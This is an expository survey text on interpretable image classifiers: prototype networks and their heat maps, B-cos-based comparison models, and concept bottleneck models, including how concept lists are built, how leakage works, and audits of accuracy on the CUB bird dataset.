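A wrong heat map can mislead someone trying to fix a network. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in a set of traffic-sign photographs and trained ProtoPNet on them. The trained network recognised every stop sign with a sticker but only 6.5% of those without one. None of the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly marked the sticker, though the heat maps of two seemed to include part of it.

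Removing these two prototypes seemed to work, because accuracy on signs with stickers fell to 21.6%. The researchers then retrained the final weights, which can only change how much the remaining prototypes count, and accuracy on these signs rose again to 88.8%. Accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The other eight prototypes had also learned the sticker, although their heat maps did not show it.

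Their alternative, prototypical relevance propagation, leaves the network as it is and replaces the enlarged map. It assigns the whole similarity score $s$ to the winning cell and divides it among the channels of that cell's feature vector $z$, so that the channels closest to the prototype $p$ get the most:

$$R_c=\frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_k\gamma_k}\,s,\qquad \gamma_c=\frac{1}{(z_c-p_c)^2+\epsilon}$$

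It then works backwards through the backbone layer by layer, dividing each unit's relevance among that unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions. In the convolutional layers, it counts only positive contributions.

In a version of the experiment with stickers on half of the training signs, the new maps showed the sticker for all ten prototypes, to varying degrees, so deleting prototypes would not have worked. Gautam and colleagues instead used the maps to sort the training images, and the best of several clustering methods separated the signs with stickers from those without, making no errors. One could then delete the images with stickers and retrain the model.

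Relevance propagation is a post-hoc explanation, and how well it works depends on the backbone. Carmichael and colleagues tested it by starting from a random image and restoring the photograph's pixels in the order given by the map. The fewer pixels it takes to recover the original similarity, the better the map has identified the pixels behind it. On a shortened ResNet-18, recovering the similarity took 25.4% of the pixels with relevance propagation and 96.8% with the enlarged heat map. On a shortened ResNet-50, it took all of the pixels with relevance propagation and 97.8% with the heat map.

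*Keep the Faith* proposes Shapley values instead. A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect on the distance to the prototype when it is added to every possible subset of the other pixels. These values add up exactly to the difference between the photograph's distance to the prototype and that of a blank baseline. Computing them exactly would take far too long, so Wolf and colleagues approximate them, and they drop the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity. Deleting the pixels that the new maps ranked highest changed the distance more than a thousand times as much as deleting those that ProtoPNet's maps ranked highest. But the new maps cover most of the bird and much of the background, so if they are roughly right, the prototype never stood for a small patch. Wolf and colleagues admit that the new maps are harder to interpret.

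### Limiting what a part can depend on

Better maps show that a match depends on the whole image, but they can't make the match local. PixPNet, the network of Carmichael and colleagues, makes matches local by cutting the backbone off at an earlier layer, where the receptive field is still small. Its software computes each cell's exact receptive field and marks that whole region instead of enlarging the grid. PixPNet also drops the learned final weights, so a class score is the sum of ten similarities.

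One version uses part of VGG-13. Each of its cells depends on a square at most 76 pixels wide, its receptive field, which covers 9.7% of the photograph on average. This version classified 75.3% of uncropped CUB images correctly. A version that uses more of VGG-13's layers, with an average receptive field of 33.5%, reached 78.1%. The most accurate version uses a different backbone and reached 81.8%, but its receptive field covers the entire image, so it is no more local than ProtoPNet. For the first version, 13.0% of the pixels were enough to recover the original similarity when chosen using the corrected maps, compared with 84.1% using the enlarged maps.

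The loss of accuracy looks modest compared with the figures for earlier prototype networks, and those figures may be slightly too high. Carmichael and colleagues found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its extensions used the test images to guide training, whereas they guided theirs with a separate validation set.

Fixed squares fit a bird's parts poorly, because a wing is larger than the square and an eye is much smaller. IsoPartFormer, which Tomczyk and colleagues built to pass their own test, divides the bird into six parts of any shape and encodes each one alone. It also encodes every pair of parts together, because some evidence lies in the combination. The class score is an exact sum of one term for each part and one for each pair. When the researchers painted over a part, the evidence attributed to it fell to 3% of the original, and this remainder came from the painted area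 itself. The terms also predicted the effect of removing a part, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the competing models.

Across 11 datasets, its average accuracy was higher than that of the earlier part-based models, so isolation need not lower accuracy. However, the main version uses a very large backbone, which may explain some of the lead. The isolation is also incomplete, because the network draws the borders between the parts from features of the whole image and weights each part by its share of the object's area. Pixels in the tail can therefore still affect the head's term by moving a border, much as a hidden pixel can change a selector's mask.

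### Why two patches match

None of these repairs shows that two patches match for the reason a person sees. In support of ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues searched the whole dataset for the patches closest to a prototype and found that they generally showed the same thing. One prototype's nearest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses. This is good evidence that the prototype responds to such heads, but the heads share many properties, any of which could be responsible.

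In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that the explanation is understandable only if the network scores patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They tested both directions of this condition on ProtoPNets with three backbones.

To find patches that the network scores as similar but a person would not, researchers started with correctly classified birds and a prototype that matched in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then changed the relevant patches by at most 8 steps on the 256-step colour scale, too little for a person to notice, to lower the similarity score there and raise it somewhere else. In their main example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had originally received. The network still classified the species correctly, so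 the prediction gave no sign that the explanation no longer made sense.

For the opposite direction, the researchers used JPEG compression, which leaves faint artefacts. They compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 alone. The network found strong, sensible-looking matches for test images from the compressed species. When the researchers replaced these images with the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same, the similarities dropped sharply. The network had learned to use the artefacts as evidence, since they narrow the choice to half of the species, but its explanation showed only a part of a bird next to a similar part of another bird.

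The second experiment matters more in practice. Carefully designed noise also fools ordinary networks, and bird photographs aren't a target for such attacks. But differences in compression, camera or scanner can easily correlate with class when a dataset comes from several sources. A heat map can't reveal this problem even if it shows the location of the match perfectly, because the artefacts are in the same pixels as the bird's head.

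The errors in displayed prototypes can also be much larger. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a bird classifier that kept an accuracy of about 85% while displaying car parts as its prototypes.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. This training protects against the kinds of alteration people think to include, but a user still can't tell which property of a patch produced the match.

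### Prototypes on B-cos backbones

A match can also be traced through a B-cos backbone, because each unit's value is a weighted sum of the pixel values. SIC, a later network by Wolf and colleagues, uses this property for whole images. It stores three training images per class as feature vectors and adds up their similarities to the new image. For each comparison, it draws one contribution map for the stored image and one for the new image.

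On Stanford Dogs, SIC classified 83.5% of images correctly, compared with 85.5% for a plain B-cos network and 87.2% for an ordinary network. ProtoPNet reached 74.7% with the better of two training recipes. On FunnyBirds, SIC's importance scores matched the effect of deleting a part much better than ProtoPNet's did (0.72 against 0.24).

The tradeoff is that SIC does not compare parts of images. Its maps show where each image contributed, but users have to work out which regions correspond, and why. One of the stored images for the class "person" has strong contributions from two lights on a ceiling. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the network responded to the lights because they resemble a pair of eyes. That is plausible, but it is a guess based on the map. The caution about exact sums also applies here.

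*COMIX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) compares images on single features of a B-cos network. The classifier first gives the new image a provisional class by copying the label of the training image with the closest feature vector. It then picks the few features most informative about this class, finds the training images with the nearest value for each feature, and classifies the image by a vote of their labels. For each chosen feature, the user sees a contribution map for the new image and one for a matched training image.

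With a vision transformer as the backbone, COMIX was less accurate than the ordinary network, scoring 74.1% against 79.6% on CUB and 74.3% against 78.9% on ImageNet. Most of the loss on CUB came from the matching, because the B-cos version without matching reached 79.2%. The evidence for better explanations is mixed. When the experimenters added pixels in the order ranked by the maps, the prediction recovered much faster than with six post-hoc methods (a score of 0.74 against at most 0.49). When they deleted pixels in that order, COMIX did slightly worse than all six. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper, so the comparison is rough.

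COMIX leaves both questions partly open. Two images can have the same value for a feature for different reasons, and in one of the paper's examples a boxer dog appears among the matches for a black cat. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that identical explanations imply identical predictions, but the proof assumes that every vote agrees with the provisional class. That class determines which features vote, and it comes from comparing entire feature vectors, a step the user never sees.

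### Does an interpretable last step deserve the name?

None of these experiments refutes Chen and colleagues' point that ProtoPNet bases its predictions on the similarity scores it displays. But the software draws the heat map and the box after the prediction is calculated, so drawing them somewhere else would not change the prediction. The scores are a built-in explanation, but the picture needed to interpret them is a post-hoc one. It is therefore fair to call the last step interpretable, but not the whole network.

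When a radiologist says that a shadow looks like a typical tumour, her colleagues can compare the two pictures and check whether they are alike in the way she means, because they see much as she does. A person who checks ProtoPNet's patches in this way may approve a match that rests on compression artefacts. So it is reasonable to ask that ProtoPNet's matches be traceable to the pixels, even though the radiologist can't explain how her visual system made the comparison.

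Restricting what each part depends on can make the location of a match trustworthy, or nearly so, and PixPNet's smaller versions and IsoPartFormer can be called interpretable to that extent. Showing why a match occurred is harder, because it requires evidence that the score changes when the visible property changes and stays the same when other things change. The interpretable last step still helps, since it reduces the decision to a list of scores that one can test individually. With birds, a person will at least notice when a head matches a stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medicine, where researchers may want to learn unknown signs of a disease from the network and so have no way to recognise an absurd match.

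## Classifiers that predict named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) scores an image for each concept on a list, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and then predicts the class from these scores alone. Each score comes with a named property, whereas a user of a prototype network has to guess which property two matched patches share. A user who sees that the score for "red wing" is wrong can also correct it and have the model predict again.

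### From image to concepts to class

Classifiers that predicted attributes first already existed around 2009, but deep networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with a small change to an ordinary network. They gave one layer exactly as many units as there were concepts and trained each unit to predict one concept. The model then has two parts:

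$$\hat c = g(x),\qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

The first part, $g$, contains the backbone and turns the image $x$ into a list of concept scores $\hat c$. The second part, $f$, turns the scores into a class and is usually a weighted sum.

By construction, the prediction can depend on the image only through the concept scores. For this restriction not to reduce accuracy, the image $x$ must contain no further information about the class $y$ once the bird's true concepts $c$ are known. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, write this assumption as $y \perp x \mid c$. It is false if two species have the same listed attributes and differ only in the length of their legs, because correct concept scores can't separate them. The model then either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in the concept scores, which is called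 leakage.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Training requires images with both class labels and concept labels. Let $L_C$ be the loss for wrong concept scores and $L_Y$ the loss for a wrong class. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures.

Independent training fits the two parts separately. The second part learns from the annotators' concept labels and never sees a predicted score:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x_i),c_i\big),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i),y_i\big)$$

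Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way and freezes it, but then trains $f$ on the predicted scores:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

Joint training adjusts both parts at once:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda L_C\big(g(x_i),c_i\big)\Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter during training. As it approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with concept names attached to its middle layer.

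In independent training, $f$ learns from zeros and ones but receives scores like 0.7 when the model is in use. Sequential training removes this mismatch. Joint training also lets the class loss change the concept scores, which usually gives the best accuracy. But the scores can then drift from the meanings of their names, as Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*.

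### Results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the three procedures on CUB, using 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays. For the X-rays, the model predicted the severity of a patient's osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The concepts were ten findings that radiologists use to assign this grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The knee figures in the table are root mean squared errors, so lower is better. An ordinary network has no concept scores, so the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the concepts from its features.

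| Model | Knee grade, error | Birds, accuracy | Bird concepts, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% | 9.3% |

On the knees, the bottleneck did no harm, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case with linear models and normally distributed inputs. If there are $k$ concepts and $d$ input numbers, and the noise in the concepts has $\rho$ times the variance of the noise in the target, then with very large training sets

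$$\frac{\text{excess error with bottleneck}}{\text{excess error without}}\le\frac{k/d+\rho}{1+\rho}$$

If there are 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs, and the concepts have a tenth of the target's noise variance, the bound is 0.1. A few cleanly labelled concepts can therefore help as much as a lot of extra training data.

On the birds, the bottleneck did reduce accuracy. With 112 concepts, an error of 3.4% per concept amounts to almost four wrong attributes per photograph. A network that predicted the concepts only as a side task, without using them to predict the class, reached 83.8%. So the concept labels were helpful, and the loss came from predicting the class from the concepts alone.

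The bird labels were also cleaner than real-world labels would be. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues labeled every photograph of a species with the attributes annotated in most photographs of that species. If most crows were annotated as having black wings, every crow photograph got that label, even when the wings were hidden.

The bottleneck helped when backgrounds changed. In one experiment, the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training and shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while the three CBMs scored between 50.4% and 51.8%. Species from many scenes share an attribute such as a red wing, so the background is a poor clue to whether a bird has that attribute. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect every list of concepts to have the same effect.

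### Correcting a score

Suppose a model gives a photograph 0.2 for "red wing" and 0.9 for "curved beak". Species A has a weight of 3 for the wing and 1 for the beak, and species B has a weight of 2 for the beak and none for the wing.

| | Red wing | Curved beak | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scores | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0.9 | 3 × 1 + 0.9 = 3.9 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |

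The model first predicts B. A birdwatcher who can see that the wing is red intervenes by setting the wing score to 1, and the prediction changes to A. This correction is called an intervention. The same arithmetic shows how close the decision was, since any wing score above 0.3 would have changed the prediction to A.

An intervention changes the model's score for a concept, not anything in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling in a knee may be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's score for swelling can improve the diagnosis, although reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the patient.

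They simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the annotators' values. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds also rose substantially, but only after several corrections, partly because the concepts were corrected in random order. Each bird correction covered a group of concepts, such as all the possible wing colours, and applied only to visible parts. The simulated expert never made a mistake, so a real birdwatcher would probably achieve smaller gains.

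Interventions worked best after independent training, probably because only then has $f$ learned from the kind of values an expert supplies. In the sequential and joint bird models, $f$ takes raw scores with no fixed maximum or minimum, so "true" has no obvious numerical value. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "true" and the 5th for "false". When they converted a joint model's scores to probabilities first, interventions worked better, but accuracy without interventions fell from 80.1% to 77.6%.

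In a joint knee model with a very low $\lambda$, filling in the correct concepts made the predictions slightly worse, because the model's scores no longer matched the concepts closely enough for the true values to help. The paper doesn't explain why interventions on the knee model were less effective when the last step was a plain weighted sum than when it was a small neural network. Both versions were about equally accurate before the interventions.

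Correcting concepts one at a time ignores correlations between them. For example, a bird with a red wing is more likely to have a red back. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, take a trained CBM and add a small module that uses a multivariate normal distribution to predict how the concepts vary together. If two concept scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, raising one by 0.8 raises the expected value of the other by 0.4. Interventions improved predictions much more with this module than in a standard CBM.

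### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

The original method needs concept labels for every training image, which few datasets have. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) therefore starts from a trained network. Its method takes some images with a concept and some without it, and finds a direction in the network's feature space that separates them. A new image's position along this direction is its score for that concept. Only the last step, which predicts classes from the concept scores, still has to be trained on the full dataset. Despite the name "post-hoc", the explanation is built in, because the new classifier uses the concept scores to make its prediction.

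These models often lose a lot of accuracy. On CUB, the post-hoc CBM classified 59.6% of the images correctly, compared with 76.7% for the network it came from. One remedy is to train a second predictor $r$ on the backbone's features and add its output:

$$\hat y=f(\hat c)+r(h(x))$$

Here $h(x)$ is the feature vector from the backbone. This recovers accuracy by bypassing the bottleneck, so part of the decision no longer has an explanation. In the example with the two species, suppose $r$ adds 2.5 to species B. After the correction, B still wins by 4.3 to 3.9, and the list of concepts doesn't show why. Koh and colleagues had warned that such side channels may contain their own evidence about the concept the user has corrected. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which studies how to make ordinary networks respond to interventions, tested this remedy on several datasets where the simple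 version had responded poorly. Accuracy rose slightly, but interventions became no more effective.

### Concepts written by a language model

Collecting even a few example images per concept is a lot of work when there are thousands of concepts, and someone also has to think of the concepts. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes symbolic concepts, which people define and usually have to annotate, from textual concepts, which come from written descriptions of the classes. A language model can write these descriptions.

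In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, a large language model, for the most important features of each class, things commonly seen around it and broader categories it belongs to. They then removed phrases that were longer than 30 characters, nearly repeated a class name or another concept, or matched hardly any training images. Without the check on class names, the classifier could give "cat" as its explanation for classifying an image as a cat.

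To detect the concepts, they used the image-text model CLIP, which gives every training image a matching score for each concept. The new concept layer is a matrix that multiplies the backbone's features, and training adjusts it until its scores follow a similar pattern across the images. If $\bar q$ and $\bar p$ are the two lists of scores for one concept, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the measure of similarity is

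$$\text{sim}=\frac{\bar q^{\,3}\cdot\bar p^{\,3}}{\lVert\bar q^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert\bar p^{\,3}\rVert}$$

with the cubes taken entry by entry. An image three standard deviations above the mean enters with a value of 27 and one a single standard deviation above with a value of 1, so the clearest examples count most. Concepts whose similarity stays below 0.45 on held-out images are dropped. The final layer is sparse, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

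| Dataset | Ordinary network | Same features, sparse last layer | Label-free CBM | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% | 211 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% | 824 |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% | 4,505 |

This was the first CBM for all of ImageNet, and it lost only about four points of accuracy. It once labelled a kitchen strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because the concept "a hat" had a score of 2.70. Setting that score to zero corrected the label. But the scores are standardised, so zero means that the image is about as hat-like as the average training image, not that it contains no hat.

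Some mistakes arise in the last layer even when all the concept scores look right. Oikarinen and colleagues fixed five of these by changing ten weights by hand. On the validation images, the changes corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. Other mistakes can't be fixed this way because the list has no suitable concept. For example, two species of snake may differ in a pattern that is hard to put into words.

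### LaBo and learning from few images

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built a similar system called LaBo. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a second language model splits them into short phrases, and software deletes the class names. LaBo then has to choose a few phrases $C_y$ for class $y$ from the large set of candidates $S_y$. It looks for a high value of

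$$\alpha\sum_{c\in C_y}D(c)+\beta\sum_{s\in S_y}\max_{c\in C_y}\phi(s,c)$$

$D(c)$ is high if the phrase matches images of only a few classes. With two classes, a phrase that matches them in the ratio 9 to 1 scores −0.33, and one that matches both equally scores −0.69. The second term uses the similarity $\phi$ between phrases and is high if every candidate resembles one of the chosen phrases. A second phrase about the same brown head adds little to this term, so the chosen phrases tend to cover different features.

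LaBo uses CLIP's matching score between the image and each phrase as the concept score, so it learns only the weights that connect concepts to classes. Each phrase starts with a higher weight for the class it describes, which helps a lot when data are scarce. Across 11 datasets, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy with one training image per class, while a linear classifier on CLIP's image features averaged 51.7%. The two were about equal with four images per class, and the linear classifier led 87.4% to 85.7% with all the training data.

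A drawback of letting a language model write the list is that the model has no access to the images. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, point out that such lists often include the taste of a food or the behaviour of a bird. The lists also don't account for what the image encoder can detect. Their system finds concepts in CLIP's features before naming them, and reached 87.0% on the same 11 datasets.

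### VLG-CBM: fewer concepts per class

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" among the concepts of a label-free CBM. Their system also begins with a list from a language model, but passes it to an object detector that accepts text descriptions. The detector draws a box around each concept it finds in a training image. The system discards concepts that never get a confident box, which removes most things that can't be seen. The remaining detections serve as concept labels, much as human annotations did in the original CBM. During training, the system also crops some images to a single box, and the model must predict only the concept in that box.

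The other change concerns the length of the explanation. If a class score depends on 30 concepts, people usually see only the five with the largest contributions. To test how much such a short list leaves out, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights of each class for CUB. The label-free CBM's prediction changed for 49.2% of the images, and LaBo's for 81.4%. A list of the top five concepts would therefore often have explained the decision poorly, even though the complete list was exact.

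They propose to set the limit during training, using what they call the number of effective concepts. With $C$ classes, $k$ concepts and final weights $W$, it is

$$\text{NEC}=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\{W_{ij}\ne0\}$$

which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. VLG-CBM uses a value of five, and deleting all but the top five weights then changed only 0.12% of its predictions. The limit also reduces leakage, since even random concepts can give high accuracy if each class may use enough of them. The table shows accuracy with an average of five concepts per class.

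| Dataset and backbone | Label-free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CLIP | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 53.5% | – | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.3% | – | 73.2% |

Older models lost accuracy when their explanations were short. The label-free CBM reached 74.3% on CUB with about 30 concepts per class, 21 points more than with five. VLG-CBM avoids most of this loss. But to see why the model chose one species over another, a user has to compare two lists of five concepts and may need to check ten scores.

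### Concept embedding models

All of these models reduce each concept to one number. If two species both have red wings, one dark and one orange-red, both correctly score 1 for red wings, so the score doesn't help tell them apart. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) replaces the number with a vector.

For each concept $i$, the network computes two vectors from the image. One, $c_i^+$, stands for the concept being present and the other, $c_i^-$, for its absence. From the two vectors it estimates the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present, and mixes them accordingly:

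$$c_i=p_i\,c_i^++(1-p_i)\,c_i^-$$

The last layer receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. In the example, the vector for "red wing" could be (1, 0.9) for the dark bird and (1, 0.2) for the orange-red one, so the second entry would separate the species. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the last layer receives 1,792 numbers, compared with 112 in an ordinary CBM.

The class loss also trains the vectors, so they can carry details that help identify the class but have no name on the list. This is why accuracy recovers when the list of concepts is incomplete. But the user sees only the probabilities $p_i$, so the explanation no longer contains everything that reached the last layer.

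A user intervenes by setting $p_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, the software randomly replaces each predicted probability with the correct value a quarter of the time, so that the last layer learns to respond to corrections. Replacing them more often made interventions more effective but slightly lowered accuracy without interventions. However, the selected vector still comes from the image. If the network mistook a red wing for a brown one, setting $p_i$ to 1 switches to the "present" vector but doesn't correct any errors about the shade in that vector.

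### What a concept means and how it is detected

Knab and colleagues distinguish concept semantics, the choice of concepts and their meanings, from concept grounding, the way the model connects a concept to patterns in the image. Earlier work often treated the two as one question. The models described so far differ in both.

| Model | Source of the list | What teaches the model to detect a concept |
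|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | Experts | Labels on every training image |
| Post-hoc CBM | Experts or a knowledge base | Example images, or CLIP |
| Label-free CBM | Language model | CLIP's matching scores |
| LaBo | Language model | Nothing further; CLIP's scores are the concept scores |
| VLG-CBM | Language model | Boxes from an object detector |

The distinction is useful because choosing concepts and detecting them fail in different ways. "Loud music" is a bad choice of concept for a photograph, and a better detector wouldn't help. "A hat" is a good concept, but the model wrongly detected one in a strainer. A language model can make the list of concepts longer and more varied, but that doesn't improve detection. The system of Gong and colleagues reverses the order by looking for recurring patterns first and naming them later.

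The survey also shows that the field is still narrow. The number of papers it covers grew from two for 2020 to 50 for 2025, but more than 80% of them deal only with images. Most use a continuous score for each concept and a linear last layer, and many recent ones rely on CLIP. In most of these models, a low score can mean that the model found little evidence for a concept, that the concept is definitely absent or that the model can't tell. For example, a bird whose wing is hidden may get the same low score for "black wing" as one whose wing is visibly brown. Concept embedding models give a concept's absence its own vector, but Knab and colleagues consider the problem largely unexplored.

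They also found no standard test of whether concept scores respond to the right evidence, and few studies of how real users handle interventions. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) have since generated artificial datasets for testing CBMs, in which researchers can control the concepts and the quality of their labels. *CBM-Bench* (2026) is a guide to evaluating CBMs.

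### Checking a decision in one's own words

The main attraction of a CBM is that a person can dispute its explanation without knowing how the network works or what the right answer is. Many people who couldn't name a bird's species can see that its wing is red. If the model gives "red wing" a score of 0.2, they can tell that the score is wrong, correct it and see exactly how much the prediction changes. None of the other designs allows this. A person can disagree with an attribution map or a prototype match, but has no obvious way to correct the calculation accordingly.

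Predicting concepts first works best where experts already reason with an agreed list of concepts. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis by looking for bone spurs and narrowed joints, so a model that scores these findings first follows the definition of the grade. The assumption that the concepts contain everything relevant is nearly true here. It is less plausible for 200 bird species, and nobody has shown that it holds for the thousands of phrases in an ImageNet model.

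Correcting the concepts also partly checks the model, because supplying true concepts should improve its predictions. In the badly aligned knee model it didn't, which exposed a problem that the grade predictions alone would not have shown. But this check needs reliable concept values from outside the model, and the label-free methods were designed to work without them.

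## What concept scores carry besides their concepts

Correcting a concept score makes sense only if the score measures the concept it is named after and the class prediction uses it that way. A CBM can fail on either count. Leakage occurs when the prediction uses information that the named concepts don't express, either through a path around the scores or through tiny differences in the scores themselves. A score lacks grounding when it responds to something other than the visible evidence for its concept, for example if "red wing" goes up because the network has recognised the bird's head. Neither failure lowers the accuracy figures, and both can raise them.

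### A species hidden in the second decimal place

Two species with the same concept labels can still get slightly different scores, because the scores are probabilities and not yes-or-no answers. Suppose both have red wings. If the network gives "red wing" a score of 0.91 for species A and 0.93 for species B, a user sees a confident "yes" both times, while the last layer can tell the two apart. With a weight of 500, the difference between the logits could be

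$$y^B-y^A=500\,(\hat c-0.92)$$

which is −5 for the first species and 5 for the second. In both cases the softmax gives the right species a probability of 99.3%.

Joint training encourages this code. The loss for a concept that is present is $-\log \hat c$, so lowering a score from 0.93 to 0.91 raises it by about 0.02, while the code lets the class loss fall from 0.69, the value for a guess, to less than 0.01. A weight of 500 is unusually large, but the network can spread the code over many concepts. If all 112 bird scores shift by 0.02, weights of about 4.5 are enough.

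If a user correctly confirms that the wing is red by setting the score to 1, this overwrites the digits that identified the species. The difference between the logits jumps to 40, and the model gives species B a probability of essentially 1, whichever bird is in the photograph.

### How the problem came to light

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the concept detector never sees the class labels. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so they could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two scores told odd from even correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores varied from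 image to image, and the variation followed the main way in which the images differed from each other.

Rounding the scores to yes or no removes such variation, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could still capture a lot about the images. The problem is worse when relevant concepts are missing. In a toy task, the label depended on three independent properties, but the model's concepts covered only two. The model's AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true values of those two properties.

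Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same effect on the knee X-rays by training models with a single concept each. Jointly trained models predicted the arthritis grade with errors of 0.44 to 0.50, lower than the 0.59 to 0.80 possible from the true value of the same concept. In their attribution maps for single bird concepts, the map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the one for leg colour missed the leg. They suspected that the mapping methods might be partly responsible. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), the maps for many different concepts highlighted the bird's eye.

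Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how leakage affects concept predictions on CUB. At the lowest concept-loss weight they report in full, a joint model identified the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1%. Correcting the predicted concepts did little to help the sequential and joint models, which still made mistakes after receiving every true concept.

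As a remedy, Havasi and colleagues pass only yes-or-no concepts to the last layer and predict each concept from the image and the concepts already predicted. Predicting concepts in sequence lets the model learn, for instance, that fur and scales exclude each other. The model named the species correctly for 81.7% of the photographs and got all 112 concepts right for 81.4%. The closeness of these figures is suspicious because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels in this version of CUB, so a network could get them all right by recognising the species and reproducing its list.

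### What the bird labels can support

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues investigated this possibility in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026). They first compared each photograph's original CUB labels, which came from one annotator, with the majority labels for its species, which Koh and colleagues introduced and most CBMs train on.

The two sets agree on about 82% of all pairs of image and concept, so they conflict on about 20 of the 112 concepts in a typical photograph. Among the labels that annotators were most certain of, agreement is still only 84%. Some conflicts arise because a pose hides the wing or tail, some because the majority vote removes real differences between the sexes or between plumages, and some because a label is wrong.

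A detector that reported only what each photograph shows would therefore match the species labels about 82% of the time, while standard models match them about 95% of the time. These models must often give the typical answer for a species when the photograph shows something different or doesn't show the relevant feature. High concept accuracy is a sign of poor grounding here, although it usually counts in a model's favour.

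Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well classifiers could recognise species from the true concepts alone. They trained three kinds of classifier on each image's concept labels, without any pixels. The best, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time. Guessing among 200 species would give 0.5%, so the concepts are informative, but published models often exceed 70%. The 37.5% is a reference point rather than a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a photograph can show how red a wing is, while the label records only whether it is red.

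### Whether the displayed scores account for the prediction

The audit uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a finished model's concept scores, to detect information that bypasses those scores. If a probe can't match the model's accuracy, the model may be using information outside the scores. The table gives species accuracy for a jointly trained CBM and for a concept embedding model (CEM), whose last layer receives vectors that the user doesn't see.

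| Model and training labels | Model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM, per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

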